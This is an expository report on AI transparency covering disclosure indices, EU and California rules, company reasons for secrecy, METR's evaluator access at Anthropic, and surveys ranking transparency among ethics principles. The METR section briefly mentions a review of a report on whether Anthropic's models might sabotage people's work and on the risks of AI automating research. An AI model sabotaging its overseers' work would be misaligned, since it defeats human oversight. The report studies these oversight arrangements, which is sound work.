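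The indicators also changed. Only nine are the same in both editions, 55 are new, and the team adapted the remaining 36 from older ones. Some became stricter. A developer used to get a point for a vague description of what its model could do, and now has to list the abilities it trained for. Others became easier, since a company now needs to name only its five largest data sources of each type instead of all of them. The team had good reasons for these changes, and *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) had announced that later editions would adjust the indicators. But nobody can tell how many points companies lost because of the changes without scoring the 2024 reports against the new list.

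The best evidence of a real decline comes from companies that stopped disclosing particular facts. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed the size of its training data (1.2 trillion tokens, or pieces of text) and the computing power and energy used in training. In 2025 it disclosed none of these. OpenAI stopped naming Microsoft Azure as its computing provider, and Meta stopped publishing how many chips it used and gave only their type. Several important companies did become more secretive, but the 17-point drop over 19 months overstates the change across the industry.

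The December 2025 edition, still the latest, scored models such as Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3. All of these have since had successors, and models released in 2026 have no comparable scores.

### What the law makes public

The EU AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, with penalties since 2 August 2026. Developers can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, separate from the one on labelling AI-generated content. Thirteen independent experts wrote this code, including Rishi Bommasani, who also helps lead the Stanford index. When Wan and colleagues finished their work, seven of the 13 companies they scored had signed the whole code, xAI had signed part of it, and five, including Meta, had not signed.

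The code's transparency chapter mostly covers disclosure to authorities and other companies. Signatories fill in a form on each model, with details such as its architecture, training data, and the computing power and energy used in training. The European Commission's AI Office can ask to see the form. Companies that build the model into their own products receive part of the information, but not the figures on computing power and energy. The code only encourages signatories to consider making the information public.

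California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations and imposes extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The law mainly addresses catastrophes, such as a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

| | EU rules and code | California's SB 53 |
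|---|---|---|
| Public | A summary of the training data, in a format set by the AI Office | A report with each new model on its intended uses and restrictions; from large developers, also a safety framework and summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk |
| Authorities | The documentation form, on request | Serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days; from large developers, also summaries of catastrophic risks from using models inside the company |
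| Companies that use the model | Information they need to build it into their products | No separate duty |

The EU's requirement to publish a summary of training data is the most promising of these duties, because companies disclose least about their training data. It applies to developers whether or not they sign the code. Wan and colleagues matched several of their indicators to the official format and expect scores to rise as a result. They also point out that the AI Act requires little other public disclosure from these developers.

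SB 53 makes more safety information public, but companies may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must then describe the type of information they removed, justify the removal as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. Readers at least learn that something is missing. Neither SB 53 nor the code requires companies to publish the overlap between training and test data or what data labelers earn.

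### Testing the reasons for withholding

Smith and colleagues list the usual reasons for withholding information: competition, intellectual property, legal or reputational risk, security and privacy. Anthropic gave one standard answer for 27 of the 100 indicators in the 2025 index, saying that the information was proprietary and that secrecy protected its competitive advantage and intellectual property. Google said it did not disclose information for 30 indicators and sometimes gave more specific reasons.

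Companies have a serious competitive reason to keep secret how they build their models. Google argued that competitors could work out its approach from a figure for computing power combined with details of the model's size, design and data. IBM and Writer do publish such figures, but their example counts less against Google's argument because their rivals had much less to learn from them than from the details of a leading model. IBM's model cost about $10 million to build, and Writer's cost about $7 to 8 million.

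However, Google's argument applies to exact numbers disclosed in combination. A rounded figure for computing power alone would reveal far less, and would still help outsiders judge how fast the technology is advancing and which developers SB 53 covers. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, suggests that companies could publish this figure immediately, given that their chief executives keep promising openness. European regulators can already ask for it, so the work of preparing it is a weak reason not to publish.

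Intellectual property can mean a developer's own secrets, such as an unpublished method for filtering data, or other people's copyright. A developer that won't name the books in its training data may be protecting itself from their authors. Wan and colleagues think copyright lawsuits discourage companies from disclosing their data, and mention that Anthropic settled one for $1.5 billion. Companies understandably want to avoid being sued, but the books' authors need the information because they may have a claim.

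Google also cited security as a reason for withholding details of its training data, saying that attackers could plant harmful material in the sources. Publishing a list of websites that a company will visit again does create that risk, but disclosing the total size of the dataset would not help an attacker. Companies can even disclose some information about their security measures without compromising them. Eight of the 13 companies, including Anthropic and Google, described how they protect their models from theft in enough detail to earn the point.

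Privacy is a good reason to withhold users' conversations and training data that contains personal details, but it hardly justifies withholding totals. Anthropic has published an analysis of the topics in a million conversations without publishing the conversations, yet no company gives detailed statistics on how much people use its main model. Privacy is also a reason for companies to disclose more about how they handle deletion requests. Several companies, including Amazon, Google and Meta, did not explain whether or how they remove a user's data from the training data when the user asks them to delete it.

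None of these reasons is a good explanation for the missing figures on overlap between training and test data. A percentage would reveal no trade secrets or personal data, but it takes work to calculate and might make a test result look less impressive. The reasons are strongest for the technical details of how a leading model was built, and much weaker for facts that mainly matter to authors, data workers and users.

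### Disclosure to evaluators instead of the public

A company can also show its secrets to an outside evaluator, which then publishes its conclusions. This resembles the court's solution for CK, in which an authority examines the trade secrets on her behalf, except that here the company shares them voluntarily. The most developed example is the access Anthropic gives METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests advanced AI models.

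METR's access to company information grew in stages. Anthropic gave it the full and redacted drafts of a report on whether Anthropic's models might sabotage people's work, which METR assessed in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that six METR staff had access similar to an employee's and compared them to bank examiners who work inside a bank. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions.

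Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR studied the extent to which AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR staff equal to about two and a half full-time people held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees and studied internal data on tests, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. The evaluators concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but said that a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not surprise them.

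Readers have to take much of this on trust. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said these confidential details could help other AI developers move faster. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, disclose that there were redactions, and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

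The main argument for the arrangement is that METR has used its access to disagree with Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) found that a February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the danger of AI automating research. A dispute over an August risk report shows why access matters. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version with the one METR read. Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and thought that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

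The difference mattered because a factor of two was close to an early-warning threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of the time was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold. Outsiders with only the public version could not have made this criticism.

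The redactions can also be defended on safety grounds, independent of Anthropic's profits. If AI research is already accelerating in a way that worries safety researchers, publishing ways to accelerate it further could make things worse. The missing evidence also might not have settled much. METR reports that a lot of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were still very uncertain.

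An outsider can't tell whether a redaction prevents a dangerous race or protects Anthropic's lead, since withholding the same information could do both. Although the redactions were supposed to be narrow, Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the best evidence on perhaps the most sensitive question METR had examined. Readers who previously had to trust Anthropic now have to trust METR as well, which is an improvement only if METR is competent and independent. Its public criticism so far suggests that it is, but it needs Anthropic's permission to return, and a company under more pressure could choose a more agreeable evaluator.

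Evaluators do not necessarily examine whether a company was right to withhold information. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the evaluators could draw on five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public report and on the company's answers to more than two dozen questions, but they did not review whether Anthropic had been right to leave that evidence out. An evaluator who can see everything is best placed to judge this and could state, for each important redaction, whether the reason seems justified.

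Evaluator access is a useful addition to public disclosure but can't adequately replace it. METR studied risks from AI research, so its findings don't help an author who wants to know whether a company trained on her books, or a bank that wants to know whether test results are reliable. Anthropic could agree to publish even the sensitive evidence after a fixed delay, since details that would help a competitor today will probably be worth much less in two years. Other researchers could then check whether METR had interpreted the evidence correctly.

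## A German survey that ranked transparency below responsibility and privacy

Guidelines, laws and company reports show what organisations disclose or must disclose, but not how much other people value that disclosure. For *User-driven prioritization of ethical principles for artificial intelligence systems*, Fernholz, Ermakova and colleagues (2024) asked people in Germany to weigh 11 statements about AI against each other. The statements cover the five principles that guidelines mention most often. Four are about transparency, three about responsibility, two about avoiding harm, and one each about fairness and privacy.

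The survey randomly assigned each participant one of four scenarios: AI that selects job applicants, AI that predicts crime for the police, fully self-driving cars, or delivery robots in hospitals. Participants read a short illustrated description and then judged the same 11 statements with that scenario in mind. Of the 457 people who started the survey in 2021, 225 finished it.

### Best-worst scaling

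People who rate principles one at a time tend to call all of them important, which doesn't help a developer decide what to do first. In an earlier online survey reported in *Relevance of Ethical Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (Rothenberger, Fabian and Arunov, 2019), 51 people rated six guidelines from 1 to 5, and five of the six averaged more than 4.

Fernholz and colleagues therefore used best-worst scaling, in which people repeatedly pick the most and the least important item from short lists. Jordan Louviere developed the method at the University of Alberta in 1987, according to the *Introduction and overview of the book* he later co-wrote about it. Each participant saw 11 lists of five statements. Every statement appeared in five lists, and every pair of statements appeared together in exactly two, so no statement could rank higher merely because it was shown more often or compared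 with less important ones.

The statement a respondent picks as most important in a list ranks above the other four, and the one they pick as least important also ranks below the remaining three. These two picks settle seven of the ten possible comparisons in a list, so 22 clicks settle 77 comparisons over the whole survey.

The score of a statement is

$$\text{score} = \text{times chosen most important} - \text{times chosen least important}$$

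If a participant picks the statement about notice as least important in three of the five lists that include it, and never as most important, it scores 0 − 3 = −3 on a scale from −5 to +5. Participants picked it as most important 64 times and as least important 652 times, so its total score is 64 − 652 = −588. The 225 participants each saw it five times, or 1,125 times in total, so its average is −588 ÷ 1,125 = −0.52. An average of −1 would mean that everybody picked it as least important every time.

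Louviere, Lings and colleagues (2013), in *An introduction to the application of (case 1) best–worst scaling*, show why it helps to ask for the worst item as well. In one example, people in Sydney compared six weekend destinations. One person never picked either of two destinations as best, but picked one of them as worst three times and the other five times. Only the "worst" picks show which of the two this person liked less. Across the sample, the scores closely matched the number of trips people said they had made, although six destinations are too few for a strong test.

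Best-worst scaling gives fairly stable results. Liang, Glover and Hawkins (2026), in *Time after time, the best–worst scaling method is more reliable than ranking*, asked people twice within minutes how important they found ten life values, such as security and tradition. People who used best-worst scaling both times answered more consistently than people who ranked the whole list both times. This supports the choice of method, but people can also give consistent answers to a badly worded statement.

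### The 11 ranks

The table gives the statements in shortened form, with the principle under which Fernholz and colleagues placed each one.

| Rank | Statement | Principle | Most | Least | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The system doesn't harm people or ignore danger to them | Avoiding harm | 373 | 56 | 317 |
| 2 | The system is secure against attacks and unauthorised use | Avoiding harm | 315 | 44 | 271 |
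| 3 | Decisions are fair and free of discrimination | Fairness | 261 | 141 | 120 |
| 4 | Audits find and reduce errors and limitations | Responsibility | 191 | 150 | 41 |
| 5 | Errors are traceable, and there is accountability for the system's lifecycle | Transparency | 186 | 155 | 31 |
| 6 | The training data and the decision-making process are correct and complete | Transparency | 201 | 209 | −8 |
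| 7 | The system respects privacy, and people control their data | Privacy | 134 | 143 | −9 |
| 8 | A human controls whether to carry out the system's decision | Responsibility | 224 | 255 | −31 |
| 9 | The decision-making process is transparent and understandable | Transparency | 140 | 291 | −151 |
| 10 | Vendors and implementers bear the consequences of mistakes | Responsibility | 118 | 286 | −168 |
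| 11 | End users know that AI is in use | Transparency | 64 | 652 | −588 |

If participants had picked at random, each statement would have received about 225 "most important" picks and 225 "least important" picks. Safety received far more "most important" picks than that, and participants chose notice as least important 58% of the times they saw it, so there is little doubt that safety ranked first and notice last.

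The order in the middle of the ranking is less certain. The published tables give no margins of error, but if people's individual scores typically lie about 2 points from the average, a statement's total has a standard error of roughly 2 × √225 = 30. The statements ranked 4th to 8th lie within 72 points of each other, so their order could easily differ in another sample. The 142-point gap between privacy and understandable decision-making is probably too large to be due to chance.

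Participants picked understandable decision-making as most important slightly more often than privacy (140 times against 134). It ranks lower only because they also picked it as least important about twice as often. Privacy has a score near zero because participants picked it as neither most nor least important about three quarters of the time. Human control has a fairly similar score because many picks of it as most important were offset by many picks of it as least important. The ranks alone don't show that participants were divided over human control and mostly indifferent between privacy and the alternatives.

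A ranking also shows only relative importance, so people may still consider a low-ranked item important. Louviere and colleagues point out that someone can pick a best leader from a list of Hitler, Mussolini and Stalin without thinking that any of them was good. *Omnivores, Flexitarians, Vegetarians, and Vegans Attach Different Importance to Eleven Motives*, a survey of 5,111 British adults about food, has the same problem. Healthiness, freshness and price scored so high that animal welfare and the environment may look less important than they are.

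Disclosure that a system is an AI came last on a list that starts with not injuring people, but people can rank it last and still want it. It does much better when people judge it separately. In the survey by Rothenberger and colleagues, "transparency" meant only this disclosure, and it averaged 4.12 out of 5. According to iBusiness' *KI-Werbung stößt auf wachsenden Widerstand* (2026), three in four Germans expect a label on products and services that use AI.

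Fernholz and colleagues hope their ranking will help developers with limited resources, but those developers would also need to know what each measure costs. An employer can add a line about AI to a job advertisement for almost nothing, while a proper audit is expensive, so it may make sense to provide notice first even though people rank it last.

### From statements to principles

Fernholz and colleagues ranked statements and did not calculate a score for each principle, so the averages below are a new calculation from their published counts. Avoiding harm averages 294, fairness 120, privacy −9 and responsibility about −53. Transparency, the principle that guidelines mention most often, comes last at −179.

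How far transparency falls behind depends on which statements are counted as transparency. The next table, also a new calculation, shows how the gap changes with the grouping.

| Grouping | Privacy | Responsibility | Transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | −9 | −53 | −179 |
| Without notice | −9 | −53 | −43 |
| Without notice and vendor liability | −9 | 5 | −43 |
| Traceability moved to responsibility | −9 | −32 | −249 |
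| Traceability moved, without notice | −9 | −32 | −80 |

The notice statement accounts for most of transparency's low average. Without it, transparency rises to −43 and overtakes responsibility by 10 points. That gap is about one pick for every 22 participants, so the two are practically tied.

Leaving out only transparency's worst statement also somewhat favors transparency. Leaving out responsibility's worst statement too, the one about vendor liability, raises responsibility to 5 and puts it back in the lead. And if the survey itself had omitted notice, the 652 "least" picks it received would have gone to other statements, probably to unpopular ones such as vendor liability and understandable decision-making.

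There is a good case for counting the traceability statement under responsibility instead of transparency. It calls for "clear traceability of errors and accountability for the lifecycle of an AI system", which combines the two principles, and an earlier draft of a responsibility statement also called for accountability throughout a system's lifecycle. Transparency would then lose its highest-rated statement and fall further behind, whether or not the average includes notice.

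The order reverses again if responsibility is defined more strictly, as answering for a system's errors. Only one statement in the survey clearly fits that definition, vendor liability, at −168. The one statement about understandable decisions is at −151, which puts explanation slightly ahead of responsibility, though the gap is again too small to mean much.

Averaging ranks instead of scores makes the differences look much smaller, because the statement about notice can then be only one place below the next statement. The average rank is 7.75 for transparency, 7.3 for responsibility and 7 for privacy. Privacy stays ahead of transparency in every version of the table, but its average is based on only one statement, and a second, perhaps about deleting old data, could have raised or lowered it considerably.

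### What the statements may have meant to participants

Some of the statements fit their principle poorly. Correct and complete data make a system more accurate, but a company can have such data and still keep everything about it secret. Another draft statement for transparency included users' control over their personal data, an idea that the final survey puts under privacy. Transparency might have done better if it had kept this idea.

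The notice statement has a different problem, because it refers to the "end user". The end user is arguably the recruiter in the hiring scenario and the police officer in the policing scenario, and both presumably know they are using AI. Passengers in a driverless car can see that a computer is driving. It is therefore unclear whether the statement covers job applicants and people under police surveillance, for whom notice would matter most. Fernholz and colleagues wonder whether participants understood what the statement meant.

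Some participants may have been thinking of applicants. In the hiring scenario, notice received about one "most" pick for every three "least" picks, compared with about one for every 14 to 23 in the other three scenarios.

The vendor liability statement may have ranked tenth of 11 because it specifies that vendors and implementers should be liable. Rothenberger and colleagues had earlier used a statement that put the blame on the operator and user of an AI system. It ranked third of six with the 51 participants and first with seven experts. Fernholz and colleagues suggest that people disagree about who should bear responsibility. This seems plausible, since someone who wants the police to answer for a wrongful arrest has little reason to pick a statement about vendors.

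Wording may have had the opposite effect on fairness. In the 2019 survey, the guideline that "bias should be minimized" came fifth of six, just behind notice, and Rothenberger and colleagues suspected that some participants didn't understand the word "bias". The later survey's statement also used the plainer words "fair" and "discrimination", and it came third. The two surveys had different participants and methods, so wording can't be the whole explanation, but Germans are unlikely to have changed their minds about discrimination that much in two years.

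### How the scenario changes the order

Safety and security took the top two places in all four scenarios, and notice came last in all four. The other statements moved around.

| Statement | Hiring | Policing | Self-driving cars | Hospital robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Audits | 7 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Traceability of errors | 8 | 7 | 3 | 8 |
| Correct and complete data | 9 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
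| Privacy | 4 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| Human control | 5 | 4 | 10 | 5 |
| Understandable decision-making | 6 | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| Vendor liability | 10 | 10 | 7 | 9 |

Many of the shifts make sense. Privacy ranks 4th for hiring, where applicants give employers a lot of personal information. Understandable decision-making ranks highest for hiring, at 6th, and lowest for hospital robots, at 10th. Rejected applicants want to know why they were turned down, but few patients need to know why a robot chose its route. For self-driving cars, people care more about tracing errors and who pays for them, and less about human control, which is hard to exercise in a car with no driver.

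The low rank of privacy in policing is more surprising, because predicting crime can involve a lot of data about people who have done nothing wrong. At one point the paper's discussion describes privacy as far more important in policing than overall, but its tables show the opposite.

The order of the principles also changes. For self-driving cars, the transparency and responsibility statements both have an average rank of 7, ahead of privacy in 8th place. For hiring, the averages are 8.5 for transparency and 7.3 for responsibility, well behind privacy in 4th place. So people ranked both responsibility and privacy above transparency for hiring, but not for self-driving cars.

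Participants got their scenario at random, so self-selection is unlikely to explain these differences. But each group had only 46 to 69 members, so a shift of one or two places could easily be due to chance.

### The sample and the missing answers

Fernholz and colleagues recruited participants through LinkedIn, Facebook and university networks, mainly at Humboldt University in Berlin. Some 57% were students and about three quarters were between 18 and 39, so the results can't represent Germans in general. Fernholz and colleagues consider the young sample an advantage because young people use technology intensively and inform themselves about it. But the people a system affects are not always the ones who use it most. Only 4% of the participants were 60 or older, although older people spend much more time in hospitals. Half of those who started the survey quit before the end, and they may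 have had different priorities from those who answered all 22 questions.

The answers date from 2021, the year before ChatGPT appeared. Few participants would have talked to a chatbot that could pass for a person or seen many convincing AI-generated photographs, so being told that AI was involved may have seemed less useful than it does now. *Was die neuen KI-Labels bringen und was nicht* (Rudl, 2026) reports that many people welcomed the EU's labelling duty when it took effect in August 2026. Only a repeat of the survey could show whether such notice now ranks higher against the other ten statements.

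The published counts are also lower than expected. If 225 people each answered 11 lists, there should be 2,475 "most" picks and as many "least" picks, but the paper's counts add up to 2,207 and 2,382. The paper doesn't explain why 268 "most" picks and 93 "least" picks are missing. Some participants may have skipped questions, or somebody may have made a mistake in the spreadsheet.

If the picks are only missing, notice still ranks last. It would score −320 even if it received all 268 missing "most" picks, while vendor liability would score −261 even if it received all 93 missing "least" picks. Transparency would also stay below responsibility under the published labels, with −112 at best against −84 at worst. The order in the middle of the table, including privacy's position, could change. If some of the published counts are wrong, finding the correct order would require the original data.

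## How the US public and AI practitioners rank transparency

The German ranking came mostly from students and other young adults. For *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI* (2022), Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues put the same questions to three groups in the United States: a cross-section of the public, people who work on AI, and crowdworkers, who are paid to do small online tasks such as labelling AI training data.

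| Group | Took part | Left after attention checks |
|---|---|---|
| US public | 743 | 516 |
| Crowdworkers | 755 | 607 |
| AI practitioners | 175 | 140 |

A survey company matched the public sample to the US census by gender, age, race, region and household income. Jakesch and colleagues then excluded everyone who failed more than one attention check, which removed 31% of the public sample. The remaining 516 people may therefore match the census less closely. The researchers recruited 156 of the practitioners through Twitter and the other 19 through mailing lists at a large technology company, and had to rely on the practitioners' own reports that they worked on AI.

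### Three tasks

Participants first picked the five most important values for AI in general from a list of 12. They then rated seven of these values on a five-point scale, each in one of four scenarios. In the scenarios, a clinic predicts disease, a bank predicts whether applicants will repay a loan, a marketing company selects advertisements, and a streaming company recommends films.

In the third task, participants chose between two conflicting values. In one question, they decided whether developers should prioritise safety or transparency when reducing risks might require keeping a system's decision process opaque.

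The survey defined a transparent system as one that "produces decisions that people can understand" and said users should be able to learn why and how it decided. This covers explanation but not the other three demands usually grouped under transparency. The survey put notice under privacy and the right to appeal under accountability, and its definitions didn't mention documentation or records. In the first task, participants saw the definitions only if they moved the mouse over a value, so some may have picked or rejected transparency with a broader meaning in mind.

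### What the public and practitioners chose

In the public sample, 76% picked safety among their five values, and more than 60% picked each of performance, privacy and accountability. Transparency came fifth. The chart has no figure for it, but its share was presumably no higher than 60%, because the text appears to name every value above that level. If people had picked at random, each value would have received 42%.

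Practitioners also had transparency in their top five values, according to *Are We Aligned?* (Yamani, Baslyman and Ahmed, 2025), which took the figures from the same chart. Their top five had the same values as the public's, except with fairness instead of performance.

The ratings in the second task look less favourable to transparency. Jakesch and colleagues fitted a statistical model that separates the effects of group and scenario from those of gender, race, education and so on. It appears to put the ratings on a scale from 0 to 1, with steps of 0.25 between neighbouring answers. For a white man from the public sample who rated the bank's system, the estimates are 0.77 for transparency, 0.80 to 0.83 for five other values, and 0.62 for autonomy. Transparency comes sixth of seven, but only about a fifth of a step behind most of the others.

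Practitioners rated transparency 0.09 lower than the public did, or a little over a third of a step. The gap was slightly larger for accountability (0.10) and smaller for safety and fairness (both about 0.06). But because practitioners rated almost everything lower, transparency would still rank sixth of seven for them.

Jakesch and colleagues can explain only part of this difference. Women and black respondents gave higher ratings on average, and the practitioner sample included fewer of them, which accounts for about 15% of the practitioners' lower ratings overall. Familiarity with machine learning had no measurable effect on transparency ratings, so technical knowledge alone probably doesn't explain the gap. People familiar with user research rated transparency somewhat higher, perhaps because they had watched users struggle with confusing products.

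Ratings depended on the scenario at least as much as on the respondent's group. The next table shows how much ratings changed when people judged a system other than the bank's.

| Value | Clinic | Marketing | Streaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | +0.03 | −0.08 | −0.16 |
| Accountability | +0.03 | −0.05 | −0.18 |
| Privacy | +0.01 | −0.05 | −0.08 |
| Safety | +0.06 | −0.02 | −0.09 |

Transparency was about equally important for the bank and the clinic, and much less important for film recommendations, which makes sense because a poor recommendation does little harm. The importance of privacy fell only half as much, probably because a streaming company collects personal data whether or not its recommendations matter. The German participants similarly ranked understandable decisions higher for hiring than for hospital robots.

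When safety and transparency conflicted, all three groups preferred safety, and practitioners didn't differ measurably from the public. But the preference depended on the scenario. On a scale that seems to run from −1 (transparency first) to +1 (safety first), the model's estimate for the same white man is 0.42 for the clinic and 0.16 for the bank, and the bank estimate is too close to zero to rule out chance. People may have found it hard to imagine how explaining a loan decision could endanger anyone.

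The survey compared transparency directly with safety, but not with privacy or accountability. It therefore can't show whether Americans would give up an explanation to keep their data private, or whether they would rather have someone to hold responsible than an explanation. The lists of five show only that more people included privacy and accountability than transparency.

### Two expert surveys with opposite results

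Khan, Akbar and colleagues (2022), in *AI Ethics*, found that transparency ranked first. Between September 2021 and April 2022, they asked 99 AI practitioners and "lawmakers", a group that includes lawyers, about 21 principles. The participants came from 20 countries and answered in English or Chinese. Of the 99, 77.8% agreed that transparency was important, compared with 71.7% for accountability and 69.7% for privacy. Transparency therefore led accountability by six people and privacy by eight.

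In *Responsible AI Principles*, a 2024 paper for a UK conference on information systems, Akbarighatar, Pappas and colleagues came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They surveyed 82 AI experts from various industries, who rated privacy, security, reliability and safety highest. Transparency was a relatively low priority, along with fairness and inclusiveness. The experts also thought their organisations did more to implement the higher-rated principles.

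The first survey suggests that a company's staff already take transparency seriously, and the second suggests that other goals will take priority over it when time is short.

### Ratings and forced choices

One possible explanation is the type of question. Khan and colleagues' participants rated each principle separately, with about 64% agreement across the list, so they could support transparency without giving up privacy. Picking five values out of 12 forces people to leave something out, as does the German survey's best-worst scaling.

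Because the same people in the US survey both rated the values and chose among them, the two methods can be compared directly. Their ratings put most values within a narrow range, while their choices separated safety from transparency by at least 16 percentage points. Forcing a choice made the differences between values easier to see, but transparency was in the middle or lower part of the list either way.

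Both expert surveys used ratings, so the type of question can't explain why they disagree either. The answers may have been summarised slightly differently. Khan and colleagues counted how many people agreed, which gave mild support the same weight as strong support. A principle that nearly everybody mildly supports can therefore come first, even if few people would call it the most important.

The meaning of the word probably matters more. Khan and colleagues listed transparency, explainability and interpretability as separate principles. In their table, 77 people supported transparency and 57 supported explainability, which had the fewest supporters of all 21 principles among both practitioners and lawmakers. The table's two groups add up to 81 people instead of 99, and its totals for accountability and privacy are slightly lower than the percentages in the text imply. Even so, explainability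 would need many more votes to come near the top.

Khan and colleagues' survey ranked transparency first and explainability last. Jakesch and colleagues defined transparency as understandable decisions, which is much closer to what Khan and colleagues called explainability, so the two surveys hardly conflict. In both, people gave explanations a lower priority than safety, privacy or accountability, and transparency ranked high only when the term was used broadly. Ethics guidelines show a similar gap when the two terms are counted separately. *Value Pluralism in the AI Ethics Debate* (Rudschies, Schneider and Simon, 2021) found transparency in 97.5% of 40 guidelines and explainability in 77.5%.

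When Khan and colleagues asked participants about obstacles to transparency, 77% thought that differing interpretations of ethical principles would have a major or catastrophic effect on it.

The choice of participants may explain some of the remaining disagreement. In Khan and colleagues' survey, practitioners as well as lawyers ranked transparency first, so including lawyers does not explain its position. But people who agree to take a survey on AI ethics may care more about the subject than most of their colleagues. Akbarighatar and colleagues also asked their experts about their own organisations, which may have reminded them of what their employers spend money on. A data breach is an obvious cost to a company, while the harm from a missing explanation falls mostly on the person who needed it.

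Even within one company, top managers and AI developers may rank transparency differently. *Responsible AI in Action*, by Akbarighatar, Pappas and Vassilakopoulou, surveyed both groups in Europe and North America about responsible AI and found that they agreed in some areas and differed in others.

### Newer surveys

The US survey and Khan and colleagues' survey, like the German one, predate ChatGPT. All four US scenarios involve systems that make predictions about people, and none involves a chatbot. Yamani and colleagues caution that the public's priorities may have changed since then.

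Newer evidence is more favorable to transparency. In *AI Where It Matters* (2025), software developers picked which five of eight principles they wanted from AI tools for each type of task in their own work.

| Principle | Share of picks that included it |
|---|---|
| Reliability and safety | 85% |
| Privacy and security | 77% |
| Transparency | 72% |
| Keeping to the intended goal | 68% |
| Accountability | 67% |
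| Steerability | 67% |
| Fairness | 32% |
| Inclusiveness | 32% |

Random picks would have given each principle 62.5%, so transparency's lead over accountability and steerability is modest. But it still came third in a forced choice, so transparency can do well even when people have to choose between principles.

The developers were also answering as users. The practitioners in the US survey, who judged systems that affect other people, often picked fairness, but fewer than a third of the developers' picks included it. A programmer repairing code that an AI tool wrote has an immediate reason to want to know what the tool did, while discrimination may seem remote in that setting. If so, developers may want more transparency from the tools they use than they think their own customers need.

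*The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (Carroll, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between whole packages of features and researchers use the choices to estimate how much each feature matters to them. The 829 participants lived in the United States, China, Germany and Australia. Each imagined using AI for medical treatment, a loan application or education, and chose 11 times between two systems. Every system had four of the 11 principles that Jobin and colleagues had found in ethics guidelines.

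Privacy, fairness and transparency were the most popular principles overall, but preferences differed by country and by use. Carroll and colleagues also sorted participants into four groups by their pattern of choices. The largest group, with 47% of the sample, showed no specific preference for any principle except responsibility, so transparency's high overall rank came from the other 53%. A company that follows the overall ranking would promise transparency to many customers who mainly want to know who will answer for mistakes.

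Carroll and colleagues interpret this group as people who leave ethics to regulators. That is plausible, but the choices don't show it directly. Some of these people may have found the short descriptions too vague to tell apart, or clicked through the questions without much thought.

The table compares the main results so far.

| Survey | Who answered | Type of question | Place of transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
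| Jakesch and colleagues, before ChatGPT | US public | Pick five of 12 | Fifth |
| Jakesch and colleagues, before ChatGPT | AI practitioners | Pick five of 12 | In the top five |
| Khan and colleagues, before ChatGPT | Practitioners and lawmakers | Rate 21 separately | First, with explainability last |
| Akbarighatar and colleagues, published 2024 | AI experts | Rate separately | Relatively low |
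| *AI Where It Matters*, published 2025 | Software developers as users | Pick five of eight | Third |
| Carroll and colleagues, published 2025 | Users in four countries | Choose between packages | In the top three |

The surveys can't show whether chatbots have made people value transparency more, because the newer ones used different participants, lists of principles and wording. Only repeating an older survey with the same questions could separate a change in opinion from the effects of different methods.

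### Differences between countries and roles

There is less evidence on how countries differ than the number of international surveys suggests. For *A cross-cultural examination of ethical issues in AI development*, Eryilmaz (2026) surveyed 127 people in 11 European countries, including Türkiye, in November 2024. Of the respondents, 28.3% agreed that AI balances accessibility and transparency with privacy and security, 28.3% disagreed and 30.7% were neutral. Agreement was highest in Türkiye and Italy and lowest in England and Germany.

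This measures whether people think AI strikes the right balance, not how much they value transparency. Someone who disagrees may want more transparency or more privacy. With about 12 participants per country on average, a few unusual answers could also change the order. Eryilmaz doesn't list this statement among those on which the countries differed significantly.

Baldwin, Ghanavati and Woersdoerfer (2025), in *Ethics Practices in AI Development*, surveyed a larger sample of 414 people in AI development roles in 43 countries in August and September 2024. Familiarity with ethics principles varied by region, company and gender. It varied more within each role than between roles, so whether someone is a developer or a manager is a fairly poor guide to how much they know. The strongest predictor was whether they knew about government initiatives, particularly the EU AI Act. The Act may have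 taught them about ethics, but people who are already interested in the subject are also more likely to read about a new law.

Practitioners' roles did affect how they applied the principles. Researchers concentrated on technical matters like explainability and fairness, while AI managers and the analysts who write a system's requirements did more to build ethics guidelines into development processes and documentation. So a company could have researchers working on explanation methods and still lack decent documentation, or the reverse.

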